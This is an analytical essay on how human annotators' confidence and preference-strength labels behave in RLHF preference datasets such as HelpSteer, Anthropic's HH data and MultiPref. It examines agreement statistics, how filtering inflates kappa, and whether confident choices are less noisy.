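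Payment can remove a reason to misreport confidence, but it can't teach people what a 70% chance feels like. People in the general-knowledge studies were willing to bet on their overconfident answers, so they apparently believed their own ratings. Feedback may help more. Jin and colleagues cite a large experiment by Haddara and Rahnev in which telling people after each trial whether they were right reduced their bias and raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy across people. The feedback did not improve their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

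Both methods compare the report with a right answer, which matters of taste lack. A developer could instead pay annotators according to whether they later repeat their choice, but annotators would then earn more by memorising their first answers. If payment depended on agreement with colleagues, annotators would do best to report the probability that their colleagues agree, which differs from the probability that they would repeat their own choice.

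### Pooling two annotators' reports

Suppose Carla and Dina judge the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers. They value the answers alike, and their choices are equally noisy. Each picks the better answer 95% of the time on 20 clear pairs, 80% of the time on 60 middling pairs, and 60% of the time on 20 close pairs. Carla says "very sure" on all the clear and middling pairs, while Dina says it only on the clear ones.

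| | "Very sure" choices | Right | Other choices | Right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 80 | 84% | 20 | 60% | 79% |
| Dina | 20 | 95% | 80 | 75% | 79% |
| Pooled | 100 | 86% | 100 | 72% | 79% |

A developer who applies the pooled rates to each annotator will estimate that Carla is right 83% of the time and Dina 75%. Since both judged the same pairs, Carla will seem to have about 1.5 times Dina's precision (β), although their precision is equal.

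The error also affects individual labels. If Carla and the other annotator disagree on a middling pair, they are equally likely to be right, but the developer will see that only Carla was "very sure" and give her answer a 70% chance of being the better one. Pooling labels from two annotation companies can cause the same error if their staff use the confidence ratings differently.

### Standardising within each person

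The usual remedy is to subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings and divide the result by the standard deviation of her ratings. Suppose Carla and Dina use a scale from 0 to 100. Carla gives 95 to clear pairs, 85 to intermediate ones and 75 to close ones, while Dina gives 70, 50 and 30. After standardising, both have scores of about +1.6, 0 and −1.6, so the difference in style disappears.

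Standardising works less well on a form with only two boxes. If "very sure" counts as 1 and anything else as 0, Carla's standardised scores are +0.5 and −2, and Dina's are +2 and −0.5. Their averages are now equal, but a middling pair still gets +0.5 from Carla and −0.5 from Dina. Standardising can't recover distinctions that the form didn't let the annotators record.

It also removes real differences between people. Suppose two other annotators report their exact chances of being right, and one is twice as precise as the other. Half of their pairs are easy and half are hard.

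| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| More precise annotator | 94% | 80% | +1 and −1 |
| Less precise annotator | 80% | 67% | +1 and −1 |

The two annotators' original reports showed who was more precise, but their standardised scores are identical. The more precise annotator's choices on hard pairs are exactly as reliable as the other's choices on easy pairs, yet the former now score −1 and the latter +1. The standardised scores still show which pairs each person found easier, but not how the two people differ in β.

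This loss may be small in ordinary experiments. With Jin and colleagues' correlation of 0.22, someone whose average confidence is one standard deviation above the mean should be only 0.22 standard deviations above the mean in accuracy. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across annotators, that is an advantage of about 1 point. The loss could be larger in annotation projects if some people read carefully while others skim and report lower confidence.

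Standardising also assumes that everyone judges similar material. Unless the developer assigns pairs at random, one annotator may get simple questions while another gets difficult medical ones. The first should be more confident, and standardising would erase that justified difference. Using one average per person also doesn't correct for habits that depend on the type of pair, like those that de Gardelle and Mamassian found. A person's average can change too. Fox and colleagues cite evidence that underconfidence lessens after therapy or antidepressants.

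To keep real differences between people, a developer needs a measure of each annotator's reliability that doesn't depend on her confidence reports, such as how often she makes the same choice when she sees a shared set of pairs again. Standardised confidence can then help show which of her other choices are less reliable than her average.

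## Do annotators agree on strength labels in HelpSteer and Anthropic's HH data?

Anthropic and NVIDIA have both collected large sets of human comparisons between chatbot answers, in which annotators could also say how much better the preferred answer was. If these strength labels reflect a real difference between the answers, and people use the labels in the same way, different annotators should give the same pair similar labels.

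### Anthropic's HH data

Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" (HH) data come from crowdworkers' live conversations with a language model, which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The crowdworkers saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. In total, they made about 162,000 comparisons.

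The form also let workers rate how strong their preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest available label and weighted the rest equally. Since people use such scales differently, this probably removed more comparisons from workers who rarely gave strong labels. A few workers' habits could greatly affect which comparisons were dropped, because about 20 workers had at one point produced about 80% of the data.

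The released HH data appear to contain no strength labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes each item as a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. Even with strength labels, we could not calculate agreement, because each pair of replies came up in a single worker's conversation.

Researchers sometimes refer to "preference strength" in HH, by which they can mean a gap between reward model scores. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) scores both replies with ten reward models and averages the gap. For one pair the average was −5.86, so the models gave a much higher score to the reply that the worker had rejected. This is an estimate based on many people's choices, so it doesn't show how strongly that worker felt.

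The known agreement figure for HH covers only which response people preferred, not how strongly they preferred it. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the pairs themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model also did a few points worse on it than on the full test set. However, the sample included only pairs on which the workers had expressed more than the weakest preference.

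### How annotators label HelpSteer2-Preference

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset keeps the strength labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators from the company Scale AI judge each pair independently. The annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then compared the two responses on a six-step scale:

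| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| −3 | Response 1 is much better |
| −2 | Response 1 is better |
| −1 | Response 1 is slightly better |
| +1 | Response 2 is slightly better |
| +2 | Response 2 is better |
| +3 | Response 2 is much better |

Annotators could also reject both responses as invalid, but they could not call a tie. Wang and colleagues ruled out ties to discourage annotators from staying neutral and to make them look harder for differences.

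The guidelines define each strength mainly by the kind of fault. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference, when both responses are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Better" is for a clear difference where the worse response is still acceptable. "Much better" applies, for example, when only one response is correct.

These labels therefore provide little information about annotators' confidence, and the form has no option for "probably better". A weak label may not even reflect a preference for the chosen response, because annotators must choose the shorter response when they find the two otherwise equal.

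The boundaries between the labels are also vague. A difference in clarity or formatting can justify any of the three strengths, depending on whether the annotator considers it minor, clear or major. In the guidelines' example of "slightly better", one explanation of photosynthesis has better formatting and more facts than the other. In the example of "better", one short paragraph on renewable energy gives some information that the other lacks. The second difference does not seem larger than the first, so careful annotators could easily disagree about strength.

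### What weighted kappa measures

Wang and colleagues measure agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared distance between annotators' labels) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

The distance is the difference between two scores on the six-step scale, and squaring it makes large disagreements count much more than small ones. Chance means pairing labels at random while keeping the overall frequency of each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

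| One annotator | Another annotator | Same direction? | Distance | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 2 better | Response 2 much better | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Response 2 slightly better | Response 2 much better | Yes | 2 | 4 |
| Response 1 slightly better | Response 2 slightly better | No | 2 | 4 |
| Response 1 better | Response 2 better | No | 4 | 16 |
| Response 1 much better | Response 2 much better | No | 6 | 36 |

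The disagreements in the second and third rows count equally. In the second row, both people prefer Response 2 and differ only on strength. In the third, they give the same strength but prefer different responses, so their choices would give a reward model contradictory training labels. Kappa combines both kinds of disagreement in one number, so a moderate value doesn't show which is more common.

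For the raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489. The average squared distance was therefore about half of what chance would produce.

### How filtering raises kappa

Wang and colleagues then cleaned the data. For each pair of responses, they kept the three most similar labels and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. This removed 10% of the pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. They averaged the three labels and rounded the result to get an overall score. Of the remaining pairs, 22% had an overall score of zero, and dropping these raised kappa to 0.878.

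Suppose five annotators give a pair the labels −2, −1, +1, +2 and +2. Two prefer Response 1 and three prefer Response 2, and the average squared distance between their labels is 6.6. Keeping only the three most similar labels, +1, +2 and +2, drops both annotators who preferred Response 1 and reduces the average squared distance to 0.67. The pair then enters the dataset with an overall score of +2 and three annotators who all prefer Response 2.

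This selection produces high agreement even when there was none to begin with. Suppose three people judge every pair by rolling a die, so that each of the six labels is equally likely. Their results can be worked out exactly:

| Stage | Kappa, real annotators | Pairs kept | Kappa, dice | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0.489 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Labels within two points | 0.843 | 90% | 0.83 | 28% |
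| Overall scores of zero removed | 0.878 | 70% | 0.86 | 25% |

The filtered values are nearly the same, so a kappa of 0.878 is almost no evidence of how well the original annotators agreed. The raw kappa and the share of pairs that remain after filtering are more informative. The real annotators clearly weren't guessing, since their raw kappa was well above zero.

Even the share of pairs the rule keeps can mislead when more people label each pair. Among any five annotators, at least three prefer the same response, and three labels on the same side of the scale are never more than two points apart. The rule therefore can't discard a pair with five valid labels, however much the annotators disagree.

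An overall score of zero also indicates disagreement about which response was better. The scale has no zero, so three labels within two points of each other can average close to zero only if all three annotators chose "slightly better" but disagreed about which response it was. Even the three most similar annotators therefore disagreed on direction in 22% of the pairs that survived the first filter. Wang and colleagues removed these pairs, which guaranteed that the three remaining annotators agreed on direction in every pair that was left.

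Filtering may still make sense when training a reward model, since the model could learn the wrong thing from a contested label. But the kappa computed after filtering doesn't predict how well a new annotator would agree with the dataset.

### HelpSteer3-Preference and the choice of vendor

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger successor with 40,476 pairs. Three to five people again labeled each pair on the same six-step scale. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general questions, science and programming, and another company, Translated, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Wang and colleagues filtered the labels much as before, but also removed a pair if even one annotator had rejected both responses.

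The filtered kappa is 0.890. Wang and colleagues compare this with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but the older figure excludes pairs with an overall score of zero, which the new analysis includes. With those pairs included, the kappa for the older data is 0.843. The improvement could come from better annotators, the stricter filter or more clear-cut pairs.

The way annotators used the scale differed much more than the kappas did:

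| Data | Annotators from | Source of prompts | Most common overall scores | Filtered kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and +2 | 0.896 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and +2 | 0.894 |
| HelpSteer3, programming | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and +2 | 0.897 |
| HelpSteer3, other languages | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 0.857 |
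| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 | 0.843 |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of real conversations with chatbots. Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the differences in scores, but neither fits all five rows by itself. The first is that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments than Translated's. But Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where scores near zero were the most common. The second is that ShareGPT prompts are older and easier, so the responses differ less in quality. But the programming prompts also came from ShareGPT, and their scores cluster around −2 and +2. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or programming answers may differ more in quality because code either works or doesn't.

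Whatever the cause, a developer who combines these datasets can't assume that "better" means the same amount in each. This is the same problem as with Carla and Dina, but between companies instead of individuals.

The label distribution also affects kappa. When most labels are far from zero, two labels paired at random are often far apart, so the same actual disagreement gives a higher kappa. The published spread of the overall scores implies an average squared distance between annotators' labels of roughly 0.87 for the general questions and 0.83 for the other languages. Translated's annotators therefore disagreed about as much as Scale AI's, and their kappa is lower mainly because they used the ends of the scale less.

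### Agreement before filtering

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the disagreements that such filters remove. They analysed the individual labels in the HelpSteer2 and MultiPref datasets.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each labeled by four annotators. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two had a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers. Annotators marked their preference as clear or slight, or called a tie, which they did about 26% of the time. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues used the separate helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, counting a one-point difference between two responses as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a clear one.

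| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa, unfiltered | 0.268 | 0.389 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with clear preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a clear preference. The kappas are far below the filtered values for HelpSteer. They are also below the 0.489 for the raw labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, but that comparison is inexact because a difference between two ratings contains the errors of both, and because Zhang and colleagues included pairs that NVIDIA normally excludes for high disagreement.

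The last row matters most for strength labels. In more than one pair in ten, one annotator clearly preferred one response while another clearly preferred the other. A developer who saw only one of these annotators' labels would think the pair was easy to judge. If strength labels measured a quality difference that everyone perceived the same way, apart from some noise, disagreements should mostly involve slight preferences.

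These percentages depend on how many people judge each pair. If four annotators each had an independent 10% chance of choosing the worse response, they would be split on 34% of pairs, even though each would be right 90% of the time. So a figure of 39% doesn't mean that two randomly chosen annotators disagree on 39% of pairs.

### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues argue that differences in preference explain most of the disagreement, and annotators' mistakes much less. They developed a list of causes by reading 100 pairs from each dataset on which annotators diverged. Three of them then independently classified another 50 such pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to a pair.

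| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed various factors in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both answers are reasonable, and careful people might disagree about which is better. In MultiPref, annotators also often disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences or ambiguous requests play a part in over 75% of the disagreements.

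Their examples make a strong case that taste matters, but the percentages are weaker evidence. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the responses, so they may have chosen a plausible cause that wasn't the actual one. If an annotator clicks carelessly on a pair with one long and one short response, the disagreement will look like a difference in taste. Many pairs that everyone agreed on presumably also differ in length or format. Classifying those pairs in the same way would show whether such differences are more common where people disagree. The three researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

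Whether a label is wrong also depends on the instructions. Under the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines, annotators should penalise irrelevant detail, so those who follow their own preference for long answers can give incorrect labels.

Other recent evidence suggests that annotator inconsistency matters more than Zhang and colleagues allow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random noise would mostly cancel out in an average, so shifts this large suggest that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction. However, judgments of harm may be more vulnerable to this than ordinary comparisons of helpfulness.

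Zhang and colleagues' data have several people's labels for each pair but no repeated labels from the same annotator, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement is choice noise. Repeated labels would help to separate that noise from differences in taste.

### Agreement on strength among people who agree on direction

Kappa combines agreement on direction with agreement on strength, so the values so far don't show whether two people who prefer the same response also agree on how much better it is. The published figures do allow rough estimates of this.

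The most useful data come from *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), in which 33 computer science students relabelled 720 pairs from Anthropic's HH data, two students per pair. The students chose A, B or neither, and said whether the preferred response was "a little better" or "much better". Weighted kappa was 0.43 for direction and strength combined and 0.40 for direction alone.

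These two values are similar, but the students didn't necessarily agree equally well on both. The combined score includes direction, so even if they had chosen the strength at random, it would have been about 0.35, based on the published percentages. The actual score of 0.43 suggests that the strength labels carried some shared information, but not much.

Strong labels also did little to rule out contradictions. The students preferred opposite responses in 19% of pairs, and in about two thirds of those, at least one student had called their choice "much better". Overall, 45% of their preferences were "much better", so if these had been spread evenly over agreements and contradictions, about 70% of contradictions would have included at least one. The students' instructions to judge "quality" were deliberately vague, so annotators with more detailed guidelines might do better.

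Filtering had the same effect here as in HelpSteer. Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of pairs whose labels were three or four points apart, all of them pairs where annotators disagreed about which response was better. The combined kappa then rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

In the final HelpSteer2-Preference data, the three selected annotators always agree on direction. Given how often each overall score occurs, kappa would be around 0.8 even if they picked the strength at random. The actual kappa of 0.878 corresponds to very roughly 0.2 to 0.5 for strength alone. Agreement among all the original annotators was probably lower, because the filter kept the three most similar labels.

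Researchers could measure agreement directly instead of relying on these estimates. Zhang and colleagues have released the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those for pairs with strong disagreement. NVIDIA also provides individual scores for HelpSteer3, but only from up to three annotators per pair. If those are the scores left after filtering, they will again overstate agreement.

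## Do strong or confident annotations hold up better?

Annotators agree only moderately on how much better one answer is than another. Strength labels could still help a developer decide which choices to trust, if annotators repeat their strong choices more often than their weak ones, or if other annotators are more likely to make the same strong choices. The few studies that have checked mostly find such a difference, typically around 15 percentage points, but its cause is less clear.

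### The same people three days later

The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, in which ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They agreed with their earlier judgments more often when they had first labelled one answer "much better".

| First label | Pairs | Same answer preferred again | Implied chance of the usual choice | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
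| Much better | 46 | 34 (73.9%) | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 29 | 17 (58.6%) | 0.71 | 0.9 |

The last two columns come from inverting the formula for repeat agreement. If repeat agreement is r, the chance of making the usual choice is p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2. In the logistic model, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), equal the product βΔu. Taken at face value, this product is about twice as large for "much better" pairs as for "slightly better" ones.

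The sample is too small to rely on. The gap in repeat agreement is 15 points, with a rough 95% interval from −7 to 37, so chance could easily have produced it. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points would take about 360 repeated comparisons.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it was calculated as if the 75 comparisons were unrelated, when each person contributed seven or eight on average. Suppose a careful participant calls nearly everything "much better" and a careless one calls nearly everything "slightly better". Strong labels would then look more repeatable, even though neither person's labels would separate their reliable choices from their unreliable ones.

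Second answers of "about the same" also affect the two labels unequally, and the formula doesn't account for them. If someone's opinion moves one step towards the middle of the scale, "slightly better" becomes a tie and counts as a failure to repeat, while "much better" becomes "slightly better" and counts as a success.

Each group had 12 failures, but the published counts don't separate ties from reversals. If six of the failures in the "slightly better" group and two in the "much better" group were ties, agreement among the remaining answers would be 74% and 77%, and nearly all of the difference would be gone.

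The implied 0.85 is also the highest average that fits the data. If people always made the same choice on 48% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, repeat agreement would be the same, but the average would be only 0.74.

The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs, where it predicted 72.8% of the choices, which they describe as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. But repeat agreement isn't necessarily the limit for a model. At that level of agreement, a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would be right 85% of the time if all the pairs were equally clear, and 74% of the time if people always made the same choice on some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

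### Agreement between colleagues

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) asked annotators directly how confident they were. Six people compared pairs of records of AI agents handling customer-service requests. They picked the record that was better on one criterion, such as friendliness or whether the agent solved the problem, and marked each choice as a guess, a leaning or certain. They worked in two panels of three, and each panel judged its own 75 pairs.

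The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, as kappa does, but works with any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three annotators were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. Two people choosing at random would disagree about half the time here, so these values mean that two annotators agreed on roughly 77% of the pairs in the first group and 64% in the second.

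The published counts also allow a comparison between every two members of a panel:

| | Agreed when both were certain | Agreed otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 82 of 101 (81%) | 81 of 124 (65%) |
| Panel 2 | 55 of 75 (73%) | 86 of 150 (57%) |
| Together | 137 of 176 (78%) | 167 of 274 (61%) |

The gap is 16 points within each panel, so differences between the panels explain very little of the overall gap, even though panel 1 agreed more than panel 2 and was also certain more often. This is better evidence than the three-day test, though it comes from only six people and 150 pairs.

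Certainty was far from a guarantee. When two annotators were both certain, they still picked opposite records 22% of the time.

Annotators were also, on average, no less confident on pairs with doubtful answer keys. Chang and colleagues had created each pair by instructing the agent to perform better in one record than in the other. A language model that had not seen the instructions judged which record was better. It picked the intended record on 114 pairs, and most annotators did the same on 84% of these. On the other 36 pairs, most annotators picked the intended record only 39% of the time. Average confidence was 1.49 out of 2 in both groups.

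The annotators may have been right to feel confident that the supposedly worse record was better in the 36 pairs, because the agent may not have followed its instructions.

### Confidence and strength in older datasets

Developers have assumed for years that stronger labels are more reliable. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators compared two summaries of a text and used a nine-point scale to say how confident they were that one was better. To allow for differences in how annotators used the scale, the researchers looked for the confidence level above which each annotator's choices should match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They then used only choices above these individual thresholds to decide which reward model was best.

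Annotators and researchers agreed about 73% of the time on average in the training data, so reaching 80% required confidence to predict agreement at least somewhat. But the researchers set each threshold to reach 80%, so that figure doesn't measure how steeply agreement rises with confidence. The method also works only if the researchers judge enough of each annotator's pairs.

In Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), annotators chose the better of two responses and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and measured how often each model scored the annotator's choice higher, with separate results for each label.

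| Strength label | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Meta adds that annotators, too, agreed more on pairs with clearer differences.

A model can predict 81% of the "significantly better" choices only if at least that share follows a pattern it could learn from other annotators' choices. Low accuracy is harder to interpret. If a model predicts 55% correctly, the choices may be nearly random, or the model may have failed to learn the subtle reasons behind sensible choices.

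The safety figures are probably too high, because Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Meta also trained the models to give strongly labelled pairs a wider score gap, which may have increased the difference in results between the labels.

The lowest label mixes preference strength with confidence. An annotator who is certain that two responses are almost equally good chooses the same label as one who can't tell which is better.

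The same confusion can arise when annotators are asked only about confidence. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), 31 annotators compared pieces of AI-generated music and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Under the guidelines, their confidence about which piece was better music was to be based on the "quality gap" between the two, so annotators who followed the guidelines were reporting preference strength.

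The annotators also chose which piece followed the prompt more closely. When the two choices favoured different pieces, annotators were less confident in both, averaging 3.31 instead of 3.73 for musical quality and 3.17 instead of 3.67 for following the prompt. This fits Koriat's view that people feel less sure when their considerations conflict, even though the annotators were supposed to judge the two qualities separately.

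### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Confidence reports depend on people having some insight into their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested a basic form of this insight by checking whether annotators notice when a choice they didn't make is presented as their own. The psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues had run this kind of test with photographs of faces in 2005 and called the failure to notice "choice blindness".

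Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's HH data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected.

Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported (95% interval 86% to 94%). One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The page then showed the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

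Wu used language models to sort the reasons that participants gave, and then checked the results by hand:

| What the participant wrote | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they chose | 18 (9%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had really chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 (21%) |
| Gave reasons too general to fit either one | 71 (35.5%) |

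Written reasons are a poor guide to why someone made a choice. About one time in five, people defended the response they had just rejected. But in a third of cases they still gave reasons that matched their real choice, so they had not simply forgotten it.

Participants may also have noticed more than they reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, so someone who suspected a fault in the website and continued would count as unaware. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Together with the 11 who had objected at least once, they make up 40% of the participants.

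The experiment has little bearing on whether confidence predicts reliability. It didn't collect confidence ratings, so it can't show whether people notice more often when someone swaps a choice they were sure of. A person may also forget a choice and still make the same one again. For example, an annotator might always prefer the shorter of two answers but be unable to say a minute later which one she picked, especially when the page shows only one of them.

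Nor is 91% an error rate for labels. The website recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap anything.

People may notice swaps more often when they have firmer views. Wu cites a study in which people detected between a third and a half of the changes to their stated moral attitudes, compared with 13% in the experiment with faces. The annotators in Wu's study probably had weak preferences about many of the pairs, since their choices matched the original HH labels only 56% of the time. To test this directly, researchers could ask annotators how confident they are immediately after each choice, before the page with the swap appears.

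### Extreme ratings that contradict each other

If strong answers reflected settled opinions, people would rarely contradict them. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets where people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies, sometimes the same reply more than once. In PluriHarms, they rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

One PRISM annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another with essentially the same meaning. At least one rating in each case can't have reflected a stable opinion, even though a rating of 0 or 100 looks like a strong one.

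These are the most striking examples. Across PRISM, the same person rated nearly identical content twice in 683 cases, and the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, the figure is 36%, but it includes requests that differed in how harmful they were, so some of the ratings should have differed. For requests that meant the same thing, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. Those figures come from only three pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people.

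Ratings can also change without changing the choice. An annotator who feels generous in the afternoon may rate both answers 20 points higher than she would have in the morning and still prefer the same one.

The more inconsistent annotators also rated the requests as less harmful, so removing them changed the average ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards leniency, but random noise can produce the same pattern on a scale with fixed ends. If a set of requests is clearly harmful, a careful person may rate them at about 90, while someone who clicks at random will average about 50 and so look lenient as well as inconsistent.

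Demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. Confidence reports might help, but the analysis compares only ratings, so it doesn't show whether the person who rated a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 would have said they were unsure.

### Easy pairs

When two confident annotators agree, the comparison may simply have been easy. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026), for example, two people read 100 sets of three stories and decided which of two candidates was closer to a reference story. In seven of the sets, the same AI model had written the reference and one candidate, and a person had written the other. The annotators agreed on all seven. When three different models had written the stories, they agreed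 on 76% of the sets.

A language model judged the same stories and also reported its confidence. On the 69 sets where it reported the highest confidence, its choices matched the human ones 93% of the time, and 97% of the time when the human annotator also reported the highest confidence. It matched them on 81% of all sets, which implies a match rate of only about 55% on the other 31. Thennal D K and Hatzel warn that keeping only the model's most confident judgments would probably favour the easier sets. The same must be true of keeping only confident human labels.

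Difficulty alone could explain the gap between confident and uncertain annotators. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. That 15-point difference, measured without confidence reports, is about as large as the one in PADMÉ.

Reading behaviour also gives some indication of difficulty. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs from the HH helpfulness data. The text was blurred except where the annotator moved the mouse, so the researchers could follow what each person read. Annotators agreed less on pairs that took them longer to read, or on which they moved more often between the prompt and the responses. But they agreed more when they re-read a response, so extra effort doesn't always mean that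 a pair is hard.

Researchers can separate an annotator's insight from the difficulty of the pair by comparing people who judged the same pair. In PADMÉ, the panel split two to one on 73 of the 150 pairs. If confidence reflected only how hard a pair was, the person in the minority would be as sure as the other two. Koriat's experiments suggest that person would be less sure, because people tend to feel more confident when they give the popular answer.

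### Shared mistakes

Annotators may also agree confidently because they share a bias, such as being impressed by neat formatting, and a repeat test would not expose that bias.

Strong preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were surprisingly closely tied to how the responses looked. When the researchers fitted a 12-feature model to the "much better" pairs alone, the differences in number of headings and in length had the most influence, more than whether the stored memories were relevant to the question. Headings and length may have made the responses more useful, or only made them look more thorough. Neither repeat agreement nor confidence can show which.

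Annotators can also make the same mistake. De Langis and colleagues found that people tended to skip the later parts of responses. If an otherwise good answer has a serious error in its last paragraph, all three annotators may miss it and confidently prefer that answer.

People with similar backgrounds are more likely to share biases. All six annotators in PADMÉ worked for the same company as the researchers and had built or used AI agents, so they may have had similar ideas of good customer service. Discussion can also lead people to share biases. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, compared with 73% on a standard set. The discussions may have corrected oversights or led everyone to adopt the same opinion.

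Confident annotations can include both easy pairs and pairs where annotators share a bias. Suppose annotators are certain about 100 pairs. On 60 easy ones, each person has a 95% chance of picking the better answer. On the other 40, a polished answer contains a factual error, and each person has an 85% chance of picking it anyway. Two annotators will agree on about 84% of the pairs, but each will pick the better answer only 63% of the time.

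A developer can look for shared mistakes among annotators by planting known errors in some of the more polished answers. If annotators choose those answers as confidently as they choose sound ones, their agreement elsewhere may also be mistaken.

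## Does higher confidence mean that a choice was less noisy?

People repeat their confident choices more often than their unsure ones, and other people agree with the confident choices more often. The same pattern appears when the noise never changes, so it is not enough to show that people are less noisy when they feel confident, or to justify giving their confident choices a higher precision in the choice model.

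### Constant noise

Suppose an annotator compares answers A and B many times, without remembering her earlier choices. A is worth 1 unit more to her than B. Each time, she perceives the difference as x, drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. She picks A if x is positive and B if it is negative. She says "sure" if x is above 1 or below −1, and "unsure" otherwise.

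| Report | How often she gives it | Picks the better answer | Makes the same choice on a fresh look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 52% | 96% | 81% |
| Unsure | 48% | 72% | 65% |
| All choices | 100% | 84% | 73% |

Her confidence predicts both accuracy and repetition, even though the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for every choice. She says "sure" when the random draw leaves x far from zero, and because x averages 1, those values are nearly always positive. As in Koriat's sampling model, she repeats her sure choices more often only because more of them were her usual choice, A.

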